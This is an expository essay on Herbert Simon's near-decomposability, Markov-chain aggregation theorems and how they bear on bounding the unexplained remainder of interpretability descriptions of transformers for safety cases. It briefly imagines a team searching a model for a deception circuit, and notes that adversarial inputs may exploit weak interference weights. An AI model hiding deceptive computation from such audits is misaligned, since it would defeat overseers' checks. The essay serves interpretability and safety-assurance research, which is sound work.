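# Near-decomposability and bounding the unexplained remainder in partially modular neural networks

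## Simon's nearly decomposable systems and what is left over in a neural network

In a nearly decomposable system, interactions within each part are strong, and interactions between parts are weak but not negligible. Herbert Simon (1962) introduced the idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* for organisations, economies and molecules. It is relevant to trained neural networks because researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations, also split networks into parts and describe what each part does. Their descriptions omit some of the interactions between parts, as well as the computation that belongs to no named part. Together, these omissions make up the remainder. Anyone who wants to argue from such a description that a network will not cause harm has to give a bound, which is an upper limit on how much difference the remainder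 could make.

### Rooms, cubicles and a small epsilon

Simon observed that complex systems are often hierarchies of parts within parts, and that interactions at different levels can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, employees in the same department usually deal with each other more than with people in other departments. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are so small that physicists can treat each molecule as independent. Simon called such a system decomposable. As the gas gets denser, the interactions begin to matter. Treating the molecules as independent still works over some range as a first approximation, but a better approximation treats the gas as nearly decomposable, with interactions among its subsystems that are "weak, but not negligible".

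Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but let some heat through, and poorly insulating partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building is close to a single temperature.

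The rates of heat flow form a matrix. Its entry rᵢⱼ gives the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. The entry is zero if the two share no wall, large if only a partition separates them, and small if a room wall does. If one lists the cubicles room by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε (epsilon). Simon called a matrix of this form nearly decomposable. For a building smaller than Simon's, with two rooms A and B of two cubicles each, it might look like this:

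| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

With these numbers, a temperature difference between the two cubicles of one room halves in about 0.35 units of time. A difference between the two rooms takes about 70 units to halve, roughly two hundred times as long.

Simon and Albert Ando had published the underlying theory in 1961, and Simon summed it up in two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each subsystem's behaviour depends on the others only in an aggregate way. In the building, once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole system. The weak coupling between rooms still brings them to a common temperature in the end, but an average per room captures its effect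 without the detail of the cubicles.

Whether a system counts as nearly decomposable depends on the choice of ε. In Simon's chemical example, covalent bonds have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10. If ε is just below the strength of a covalent bond, matter separates into molecules. A lower ε keeps molecules together in larger pieces. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) accordingly treats decomposability as a continuum, from systems that separate completely to systems that do not separate at all.

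Simon held that nearly decomposable systems are a very small fraction of conceivable systems but common in nature, and explained this with a parable about two watchmakers. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch in a single run and loses the whole unfinished watch when interrupted, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the first watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon argued that evolution likewise favours systems that grow out of stable pieces.

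The argument does not carry over to a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights together, in small steps, and no half-finished module has to survive on its own. A trained network may still be nearly decomposable, but one has to measure that rather than assume it. Simon also allowed that the hierarchy we see might partly reflect the observer, since complex systems without it could escape our understanding. Real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and a later commentary with the same title as Simon's paper, *The architecture of complexity*, says Simon hoped these connections matter less.

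### What a transformer computes

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights, which training has set, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The numbers that a given input produces along the way are the network's activations, and one position in such a list is a neuron. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector of d numbers, and updates the vectors layer by layer until it can compute from them a probability for every possible next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

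h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors at all token positions. The attention module has several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each module adds its output to h instead of overwriting it, so after any layer h equals the original token vectors plus all module outputs so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

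This design makes it fairly easy to describe how two modules influence each other. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A module reads the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix, and writes to it by adding the result of multiplying by an output matrix. The product of a later module's input matrix and an earlier module's output matrix measures how much the later module picks up of what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, and they are the nearest thing in a transformer to Simon's heat coefficients. Where two modules use separate directions of the stream, the product is zero and the modules do not interact directly. There is room for this kind of separation because an attention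 head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

The number of neurons sharing the residual stream works against near-decomposability. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one, and about as many still have to read from it. Simon found a milder version of this problem in economics, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors, and he had to modify his notion of decomposability to account for it. Unlike in Simon's building, the strength of the interactions also changes with the input. The virtual weights between modules are constant, but attention patterns and the nonlinear functions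 in the MLPs depend on the input, so two modules that hardly interact on one text may interact strongly on another.

### More features than dimensions

Dividing a transformer into neurons, heads or layers works badly, although these are the obvious units because engineers designed the architecture around them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things and that whole layers are too coarse.

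A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is something like "the subject is plural" or "this is a French word". A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at a time, the network can give each its own direction with only slight interference between them. Each neuron then helps represent many features. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons came to respond to several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

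The usual tool for recovering such features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder takes an activation vector h, now at a single token position, and turns it into a much longer list z of feature strengths. The W's are matrices of learned weights, the b's are learned constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation ĥ of the original. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

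‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second, the sum of the absolute values of the feature strengths, penalises the use of many features at once, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the first. An SAE trained with a larger λ therefore uses fewer features at once but produces a worse copy. Afterwards, a person or another model names each feature by examining the texts on which it is most active.

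A name is only a guess about what a feature does. To test it, researchers use ablation: they replace the activation of a feature, a head or some larger part with an uninformative value, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare the outputs. The replacement may be zero, the average over a data set, or the value from a run on an altered input. With M as some measure of the output, the effect of ablating a part S on an input x is

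effect of S = M(network on x) − M(network on x with S replaced)

A typical case is subject-verb agreement. A model should give a higher probability to "is" after "The teacher" and to "are" after "The teachers", and M can be the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verbs. If ablating a feature for plural subjects changes M a lot, the feature matters for the choice of verb. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of components that they claim produces a given behaviour.

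### Coupling and undescribed computation

An SAE never copies its input perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the shortfall in view by writing an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + e

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ its strength on the input at hand (zero for most features), b a constant vector and e the reconstruction error. Since e is by definition whatever the SAE missed, the equation holds exactly, however poor the SAE is. It also makes clear what an ablation of features can test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual procedure: the experimenters insert the SAE into the running network, add e back in, and set the strength of one feature to zero while they leave e as it was. An experiment of this kind measures what the feature does. Whatever e contributes stays in place throughout.

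A position in the residual stream receives contributions from many modules, and the equation extends to that case. Apart from one additive term, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives the stream as

x = sum over all earlier modules of (the module's named features + the module's error)

This line contains both leftovers. Suppose a later module B reads x and helps to choose the verb after "The teachers". A researcher describes B as relying on a feature for plural subjects, which module A writes. B also responds slightly to a named feature that module C writes to mark relative clauses, but the researcher leaves out that link as too weak to mention. The omitted link is ignored coupling, because both ends have names and only the influence between them is missing from the description. A and C also add their errors to the stream, and B reads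 those too. B's response to these errors is undescribed computation, which no named part accounts for.

In Simon's example of a building divided into cubicles, only the coupling between blocks can be left unexplained. Every cubicle's temperature is measured and has a row in the matrix, so anyone who ignores the entries outside the blocks knows which entries they are and that none exceeds ε. The description of a neural network leaves out some of the components themselves, so the unexplained remainder includes those components as well as coupling.

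That changes what a researcher can do about the remainder. An ignored coupling has a known source and destination, so one can ablate the source and record the effect. The error e is a vector with no known interpretation, and one can delete it and measure the damage without learning what it did. Sharkey and colleagues call its contents "everything else" and consider carrying it along an inadequate solution. When Marks and colleagues removed the SAE errors from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the model was severely disrupted, though the errors of their SAEs made up just 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a significant part of the error can be predicted from the activation itself, so the error contains structure that the SAE failed to pick up.

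Even if an SAE reproduced activations with zero error, some of the network's computation would remain undescribed. An SAE describes activations, which are the inputs and outputs of the network's operations, but the operations themselves are in the weights. Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE may reconstruct an activation differently from how the network computes it, so it can reproduce the values accurately while misrepresenting how they arose. The remainder therefore includes more than the e in the equation, though e is the easiest part to measure.

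### Why a safety argument needs a bound

A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence, that a system will not cause a stated harm in a stated setting. The document containing it is called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Car makers, healthcare and other fields followed, and since 2024 it has spread to the most capable AI systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has made them a research programme. Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI versions so far for mostly arguing that tests at release found nothing wrong, whereas they say an aircraft engine counts as safe because of decisions its makers took throughout its development.

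Evidence from inside the network could strengthen such a case, since tests of behaviour cover only the inputs that someone tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, gives mechanistic interpretability this role if the techniques are "thorough enough". A researcher who explores a model out of curiosity doesn't have to meet that condition. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to account for. That can be a good scientific result, because it shows a previously unknown mechanism and later work can fill in the rest or correct it. The survey describes how this happened, without harm to anyone, with small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023, a second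 argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third found both incomplete and proposed an explanation that incorporated them.

People making a safety argument cannot wait for the correction. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computation, though the circuit may be in the other 70%. They advise stating the coverage with the claim, for example that no such circuit turned up among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate how much each component contributes to the behaviour. This is honest and stops readers from mistaking a partial search for a complete one, but it does not show how much harm the unexamined part could do. The size of that part does not settle the question, because even a small share of the computation can be decisive on the input that matters,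 and a large share can be irrelevant to the harm.

What the argument needs is a number B that limits the effect of the remainder on the harm itself. Suppose the harm is a forbidden action, and that on the inputs the argument covers, the network's probability of taking it differs from the probability that the description gives by no more than B. Then

network's probability ≤ description's probability + B

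If the description gives 0.1% and the safety argument tolerates 1%, any B up to 0.9 percentage points is small enough. A B of 100 percentage points is vacuous because it holds for every network. The size of e alone does not determine B, because later layers can enlarge a small error or cancel a large one before it reaches the output.

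## When weak coupling can be ignored and when it cannot

The error from ignoring a weak coupling depends on how long the system runs and what one wants to know about it. Ando and Simon worked this out in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961) for linear systems, in which a fixed matrix turns each state into the next. Simon's two propositions about the building summarise their theorem. The theorem is easiest to follow on a Markov chain, a system that jumps between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities.

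### A chain with four states

Suppose states 1 and 2 form block one, and states 3 and 4 form block two. At each step the system switches to the other state of its block with probability 0.3, crosses to one particular state of the other block with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays where it is:

| from \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.01 |
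| **3** | 0.01 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| **4** | 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Multiplying the starting probabilities by this matrix t times gives the probabilities of the four states after t steps. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which one multiplication scales a particular pattern of probabilities. An even spread over all four states has eigenvalue 1, so it never changes. A difference between the totals of the two blocks has eigenvalue 0.98. Differences between the two states of a block have eigenvalue 0.40 or 0.38, depending on whether they point the same way in both blocks. After five steps, about 90% of a difference between blocks is left, but only about 1% of a difference within a block.

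After five steps, a system that starts in state 1 has a 48.1% probability of being in state 1, 47.1% of being in state 2, and 4.8% of being in block two, so the probabilities within block one have settled while little probability has moved to block two.

If we ignore the coupling by replacing each 0.01 with zero, we predict that the system never leaves block one. The error after t steps is the probability that the system is outside block one, which is (1 − 0.98ᵗ)/2. It is 1% after 1 step, about 9% after 10 and about 32% after 50, and it approaches 50% in the long run.

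The other simplification keeps the coupling and drops the detail inside the blocks. It tracks only the total probability of being in each block, and at every step 1% of each block's total moves to the other block. This two-variable model gives the exact totals for this chain at all times, because both states of a block have the same chance of leaving it. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, expect only a small percentage of the chains in real applications to allow such an exact reduction. Suppose instead that the only link between the blocks joined states 1 and 3. A system in state 1 would then cross with probability 2% at each step, and a system in state 2 could not cross. After a few steps, the system would be in state 1 or state 2 with nearly equal probability, so the average crossing probability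 of 1% would be close to correct. One number can stand in for a block because the probabilities within a block settle much faster than probability moves between blocks.

### What the theorem guarantees

*Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) states the theorem for two blocks. For any chosen tolerance and given internal dynamics of the blocks, there are a coupling strength δ and a time T such that the following holds whenever the actual matrix is within δ of a completely decoupled one. Up to time T, the model without coupling is accurate to within the tolerance. The model with one variable per block gives the block totals to within the tolerance at all times. After T, the block totals can also be used to recover the individual probabilities, because those within each block are nearly its total multiplied by a fixed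 pattern.

*On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models* (Courtois, 1971) applies the theorem to queues in time-sharing computers, which settle in the same order as Simon's building, first within the blocks and then between them. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) proves the theorem qualitatively by following the powers of the matrix. After fairly few multiplications, the rows inside each diagonal block become nearly identical, so the starting state within the block no longer matters. In the limit, all the matrix's rows agree, so the starting block no longer matters either.

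Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, apply the theorem to problems such as studying one country's economy with little regard for the rest of the world. They explain that for any standard of approximation, some non-zero level of coupling is weak enough to meet it. A safety argument also needs to establish how weak the coupling must be in a particular system, which the theorem does not specify. According to Yu and colleagues, this threshold, δ, can depend on every entry of the diagonal blocks, so applying the theorem requires full knowledge of the system. The exchange between blocks must also be slower than the settling within the slowest block, and they see little reason why a large, varied network should develop such uniform time scales on its own.

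Yu and colleagues therefore prove a version for a single module, using a score called severability, which is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that a system starting in the module has not left it by time t, and the other measures how little its position at that time depends on where in the module it started. In the four-state chain, the severability of each block peaks at 0.974 after four steps. Up to the peak, one can neglect the module's effect on its surroundings, and afterwards a single variable can replace the module. The error is at most one minus the severability, multiplied by a constant that depends only on the number of states in the module.

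### What the accuracy depends on

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, turned the guarantee into an estimate of the error. The accuracy depends on the maximum degree of coupling between the blocks and on each block's indecomposability and conditioning. The maximum degree of coupling is the largest probability, over all states, of leaving the current block in one step. Dayar and Stewart give it as 0.001 for an eight-state example of Courtois's. Indecomposability is the extent to which a block does not itself split into nearly separate parts. Conditioning describes how much small changes in a block's entries affect results computed from it.

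The four-state chain shows that whether weak coupling can be ignored also depends on how quickly each block settles. Suppose the exchange within each block falls from 0.3 to 0.02, while the exchange across blocks stays at 0.01. The eigenvalues become 1, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94. A difference within a block now takes about 17 steps to halve, compared with about 34 for a difference between blocks. Although the coupling is unchanged, there is no longer a period when the blocks have settled but not yet mixed.

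Truffet notes in *Near Complete Decomposability* that, for small couplings, the error of Courtois's method is of the same order as the coupling. Near-decomposability alone does not justify a tighter error bound. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) contains a nearly decomposable chain for which a general error bound on reduced chains cannot be tightened.

Small errors in measuring the coupling can also have large effects. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, concludes that the long-run distribution of these chains is quite sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities, though not arbitrarily so. For example, if two blocks each have a 0.01 probability of crossing to the other, the long-run probability of block two is one half. If the probability of crossing from block one to block two is 0.02 instead, the long-run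 probability of block two is two thirds, so an error of one percentage point in a weak link changes the long-run probability by about 17 points.

### Many weak links

Simon's ε limits each cross-block entry separately, whereas the degree of coupling adds up all the cross-block entries in a row. In a system with many modules, the degree of coupling can therefore be much larger than ε. Suppose there are 100 modules, each with an influence of 1 on itself and 0.01 on every other module. Each module then receives 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 from the others, almost as much as from itself. If the influences between modules have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √99 × 0.01, or 0.10, in size. A bound that assumes this cancellation is justified only if someone has shown that no input within its scope lines up the signs.

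Features in superposition have many weak links of this sort. A 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, calls them interference weights. When two layers both hold features in superposition, many of the weights between those features result only from interference. These weights are real connections in the model, but they are essentially noise, and they don't help its performance and may harm it. The note mentions a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that lead a network to a wrong answer. If that is correct, an attacker can choose changes whose small effects through many of these weights have the same sign and add up.

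Simon argued that strong links tend to stay inside subsystems because, in many systems, the capacity for strong interactions gets used up. An oxygen atom that forms both of its bonds with another oxygen atom has none left for anything else, and a person can hold only one conversation at a time. The residual stream has no such limit, since any number of later modules can read the same vector without using it up. It is closer to mass communication, where Simon noted that the limit on conversations does not restrict the size of the audience.

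### Can a weak link decide the outcome?

Watson and Pollack argue in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems* that sparse or weak connections between modules can still be important. Their example has four genes in two modules, with stronger links inside each module than between them. Each gene is on or off, and its probability of being on at the next step is the share of its incoming links that come from genes now on. When the second module's genes are both off or both on, the first module is most stable with both of its genes in that same state.

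The strength of this effect depends on the time scale. If links from the other module make up 1% of the total, a module with both genes on has a 0.99², or about 98%, chance of keeping that state at each step while both genes in the other module are off. Over a few steps the influence is negligible, but over many steps it brings the two modules into agreement. This fits Simon's propositions, which allow other modules to matter in the long run.

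Watson and Pollack raise the harder objection that, in nonlinear systems, one module can be highly sensitive to small changes in another even when few connections join them. For example, a unit might switch on when its total input exceeds 10. If its own module supplies 9.99, an outside input of 0.02 switches it on, and a theorem about linear systems does not cover that jump. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, similarly calls Simon's hope about connections that cut across the hierarchy "a little optimistic", because those connections are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict in general. He prefers to think of complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable, though he calls Simon's work indispensable.

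Simon's approach still has considerable merit. In the gene example, only two of a module's four states can ever be the most stable, whatever the other module does, so we can rule out the other two without looking at the rest of the system. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* reports that the approximation with one variable per block appears quite robust in much of the numerical work when the time scales are far apart. Fisher and Ando mention an extension of the main results to one important class of nonlinear systems.

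Yu and colleagues also tested the idea on a nonlinear simulation of a power grid made of three identical sub-grids with a few links between them. They replaced the detailed state of one part with a single value. When that part was one of the three sub-grids, with severabilities of 0.75 to 0.81, the rest of the grid behaved much as before. When they cut the grid arbitrarily into two parts, with severabilities of 0.61 and 0.65, the simulation was badly wrong. This is evidence that the approach can work outside linear systems, at least near a stable state, and that its success depends heavily on the choice of boundaries.

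### From time steps to layers

These results apply to neural networks only by analogy, because the theorem itself does not carry over. The analogy treats a network's layers as time steps, or the successive tokens that a language model generates and reads back. In a Markov chain, blocks settle because the same matrix acts repeatedly and the powers of its small eigenvalues vanish. In a single pass, a transformer applies each layer once, and the layers are nonlinear and have different weights. Nothing guarantees that a module settles before other modules affect it, or that later layers respond only to an average of its activity. Within a pass, influence also runs one way, from earlier layers to later ones. Courtois reports that Ando and Fisher extended the theorem to systems with strong one-way influences, but in the short run the extension allows one to neglect only the weak feedback in the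 opposite direction.

One can still keep account of errors step by step. Let hₗ be the activation vector after layer l, and let F be the function that the next layer computes. A simplified description replaces F by F̂ and arrives at ĥₗ instead of hₗ. Write e(l) for the length of the difference ĥₗ − hₗ. After the next layer, the difference is

F̂(ĥₗ) − F(hₗ) = [F̂(ĥₗ) − F(ĥₗ)] + [F(ĥₗ) − F(hₗ)]

The first bracket is the new error, caused by whatever the description leaves out of this layer, whether ignored coupling or undescribed computation. Let r be an upper limit on its length. The second bracket is the old error after the real layer has acted on it. If the layer enlarges the difference between two inputs by at most a factor g, the amplification, then this bracket has length at most g·e(l). It follows that

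e(l+1) ≤ g·e(l) + r

and, starting without error, that after L layers

e(L) ≤ r·(1 + g + g² + … + gᴸ⁻¹)

In a Markov chain g is never more than 1, because a step cannot increase the amount of misplaced probability. With r = 0.01, the recursion limits the error in the four-state chain to 10% after 10 steps and 50% after 50, compared with actual errors of 9% and 32%. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) likewise uses the mismatch in a single step to bound the error of a reduced chain. A neural network has no such ceiling on g. The following values are for r = 0.01, with lengths measured relative to a typical activation:

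| Amplification g | 8 layers | 32 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 205 |

If g is 0.9, old errors shrink with each layer and the total levels off at r/(1 − g) = 0.10, however deep the network is. If g is 1, the errors add up. If g is 1.1, the bound after 32 layers is twice the length of the activation itself, which is too large to be useful in a safety argument. Llama-3-8B, a model in which researchers have measured amplification directly, has 32 layers. Proofs about whole networks face the same compounding.

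Ignoring the rescaling step, g = 1 is the natural starting point for a transformer, because modules only add to the residual stream, so an existing error passes through unchanged unless a module reacts to it. If the module's output changes by a tenth of the error's length, the error can end up between 0.9 and 1.1 times as long, depending on the direction of the change. The table therefore covers fairly mild reactions. The recursion also assumes the worst direction at every layer. Real errors may lie in directions that later layers hardly use, and the true error is then much smaller than the limit.

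In theoretical work on superposition, errors grow across layers in some constructions and shrink in others. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes how to pack many small circuits into one network. It corrects an earlier version that miscalculated how errors propagate, so that they "blow up too much over multiple layers". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* constructs error-correction layers that let a network with d neurons per layer emulate circuits about d^1.5 wide and of any polynomial depth. In the recursion, such layers keep g below 1 for the errors they correct. However, these networks are theoretical constructions, and training need not produce anything similar.

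Generation adds a further difficulty, because the network picks one token after each pass, and a small difference in probabilities can change which token it picks. Suppose the description and the network pick different tokens at most 1% of the time while their texts still agree. The probability that the texts have diverged could then reach 40% after 50 tokens and 63% after 100. After they diverge, the two read different inputs, so a bound on the error in a single pass over the same text no longer limits how much they can differ. The differing token may be a harmless synonym, or it may lead the network to an action that the description did not predict.

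## Choosing the modules and measuring the coupling between them

How strongly the parts of a network influence one another depends on how we divide it. In Simon's building, the walls determine which cubicles belong together. If we instead grouped cubicle A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, the large entries of the matrix would fall outside the blocks, and the building would no longer look nearly decomposable. A trained network has no such walls to guide the choice of modules. A module can even be a set of directions in activation space, each involving many neurons, rather than a group of whole neurons.

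The measured coupling between two functions can depend on whether the modules are neurons or directions, as a network with two neurons shows. Suppose it has to represent two signals, a and b, each of which is +1 or −1. The first neuron holds a + b and the second holds a − b. A later layer recovers a as half the sum of the two neurons, and b as half their difference. Setting either neuron to zero leaves both recovered signals correct on half of the inputs and makes them zero on the other half, where accuracy is no better than chance. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% on both signals, so the two functions look completely entangled. Removing the direction in which the two neurons rise together instead lowers accuracy on a to 50%, which is chance, and leaves accuracy on b at 100%. With the same weights, the coupling is as large as the main effect when the modules are neurons and zero when they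 are directions.

The amount of coupling also depends on the number of modules. Treating the whole network as one module leaves no coupling between modules, but it explains nothing about the network. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, into a preset number of modules. With ten modules, one covers algorithmic programming. With twenty, that module splits into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. Any influence between these smaller modules was internal to the original module but now counts as coupling.

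### Connection weights and shared activity

The cheapest measure uses only the weights. Graph modularity, written Q, compares the connection strength inside modules with what chance would produce. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, give the version for weighted connections. Let Aᵢⱼ be the strength of the connection between units i and j, ignoring sign and direction, let kᵢ be the sum of all connections of unit i, and let W be the sum of all the kᵢ. Then

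Q = (1/W) · Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/W)

where the sum runs over all pairs i, j in the same module. The subtracted term is the strength one would expect between i and j if each unit kept its total but connected at random. For the four-cubicle building in the first section, Q is 0.495 when the modules are the two rooms and −0.5 when they are the wrong pairs, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2.

Q is useful for comparing divisions of the same network, but its size is hard to interpret. It is 0.5 for two equal modules with no connections between them, and 0.9 for ten. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) defines the modularity of a layer as the highest Q that any grouping of its units achieves. This maximum is never negative, because putting all units in one module gives a Q of zero, and it is usually positive even when the connections are random.

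Researchers compare trained networks with shuffled ones, which have the same weights in random positions. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained networks are typically easier to divide into clusters than randomly initialised ones, and often easier than shuffled ones. The results vary with the training data. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), every network trained on pictures of clothing divided more cleanly than all 320 of its shuffled versions, as did two thirds of those trained on handwritten digits but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Even the trained networks remained "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

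Weights also have no fixed scale. Many networks use the ReLU nonlinearity, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it generally changes Q but leaves the network's outputs the same.

By a second measure, shared activity, two units are related if they tend to be active on the same inputs. This measure can give very different results from the weights. Tomoda and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every time step, to separate two mixed signals. During training they penalised the information that one half of the units carried about the other half. Q was 0.375 when computed from correlations in activity and 0.088 when computed from the weights of the same networks.

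Two modules may share little activity because one of them contributes almost nothing, not because they divide the work. In a related memory task, 10 of 20 training runs did not produce clearly modular weights. Tomoda and colleagues show one of these runs in detail. One half of the units did nearly all the work, while the other half had lost most of its connections and produced mainly noise, so the two halves shared little information.

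Lange and colleagues tested whether units that respond alike also have similar effects. In small image classifiers, they grouped units by their responses to inputs and, separately, by their influence on the output or on the training loss. Different measures of response mostly agreed, as did different measures of influence, but the groupings by response had little in common with the groupings by influence. A safety argument is about what the network does, so it needs modules defined by their effects, which ablation measures most directly.

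### A coupling matrix from ablations

The results of ablating each module in turn can be arranged like Simon's matrix of heat flows. Entry Cᵢⱼ is the loss in function j when one ablates module i. The following numbers are invented, and give the loss of accuracy in percentage points for a model with three modules:

| Ablated module | Grammar | Arithmetic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammar module** | 40 | 1 | 2 |
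| **Arithmetic module** | 0 | 35 | 12 |
| **Code module** | 1 | 3 | 30 |

The diagonal entries show that each module matters for its own function. Without that, small entries elsewhere would mean little, because a module that does nothing has zeros in its whole row. The largest off-diagonal entry is 12. Unlike the building's matrix, this one is not symmetric, because code depends on the arithmetic module much more than arithmetic depends on the code module.

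If the tolerance ε is 3 points, this division into three modules fails. Merging the arithmetic and code modules leaves no entry above 2 points between the merged module and the grammar module. One would still have to ablate the merged module as a whole, since removing both parts together can do damage that removing either one alone does not. When there are many modules, one also has to add up the entries below ε, for the reasons given in the previous section.

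Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, measured a matrix of this kind for six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of the MLP neurons contributed most. They then ran the model on a question from a different task and set these neurons to the values they take on the other question in that question's pair.

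Ablating the neurons for one task reduced accuracy on another by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Neurons for language tasks were the most specialised. Ablating them reduced accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks in other domains. For physical reasoning, the reductions were 16.0 and 4.1 points.

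This is good evidence that large language models have some modular structure, but the size of the coupling depends on how many neurons one counts as the module. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with larger and smaller sets:

| Share of neurons ablated | Loss in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
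| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The measured coupling also depends on the values that replace the ablated activations. In the same model, ablating the neurons for physical reasoning reduced performance in other domains by 3.6 points when the replacements came from the other question, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and by 0.6 points when they were averages or zeros. The loss within physical reasoning also fell, from 14.9 points to 1.8 with averages and 3.7 with zeros. A statement such as "the coupling is 2%" is therefore incomplete without the size of the modules and the type of ablation.

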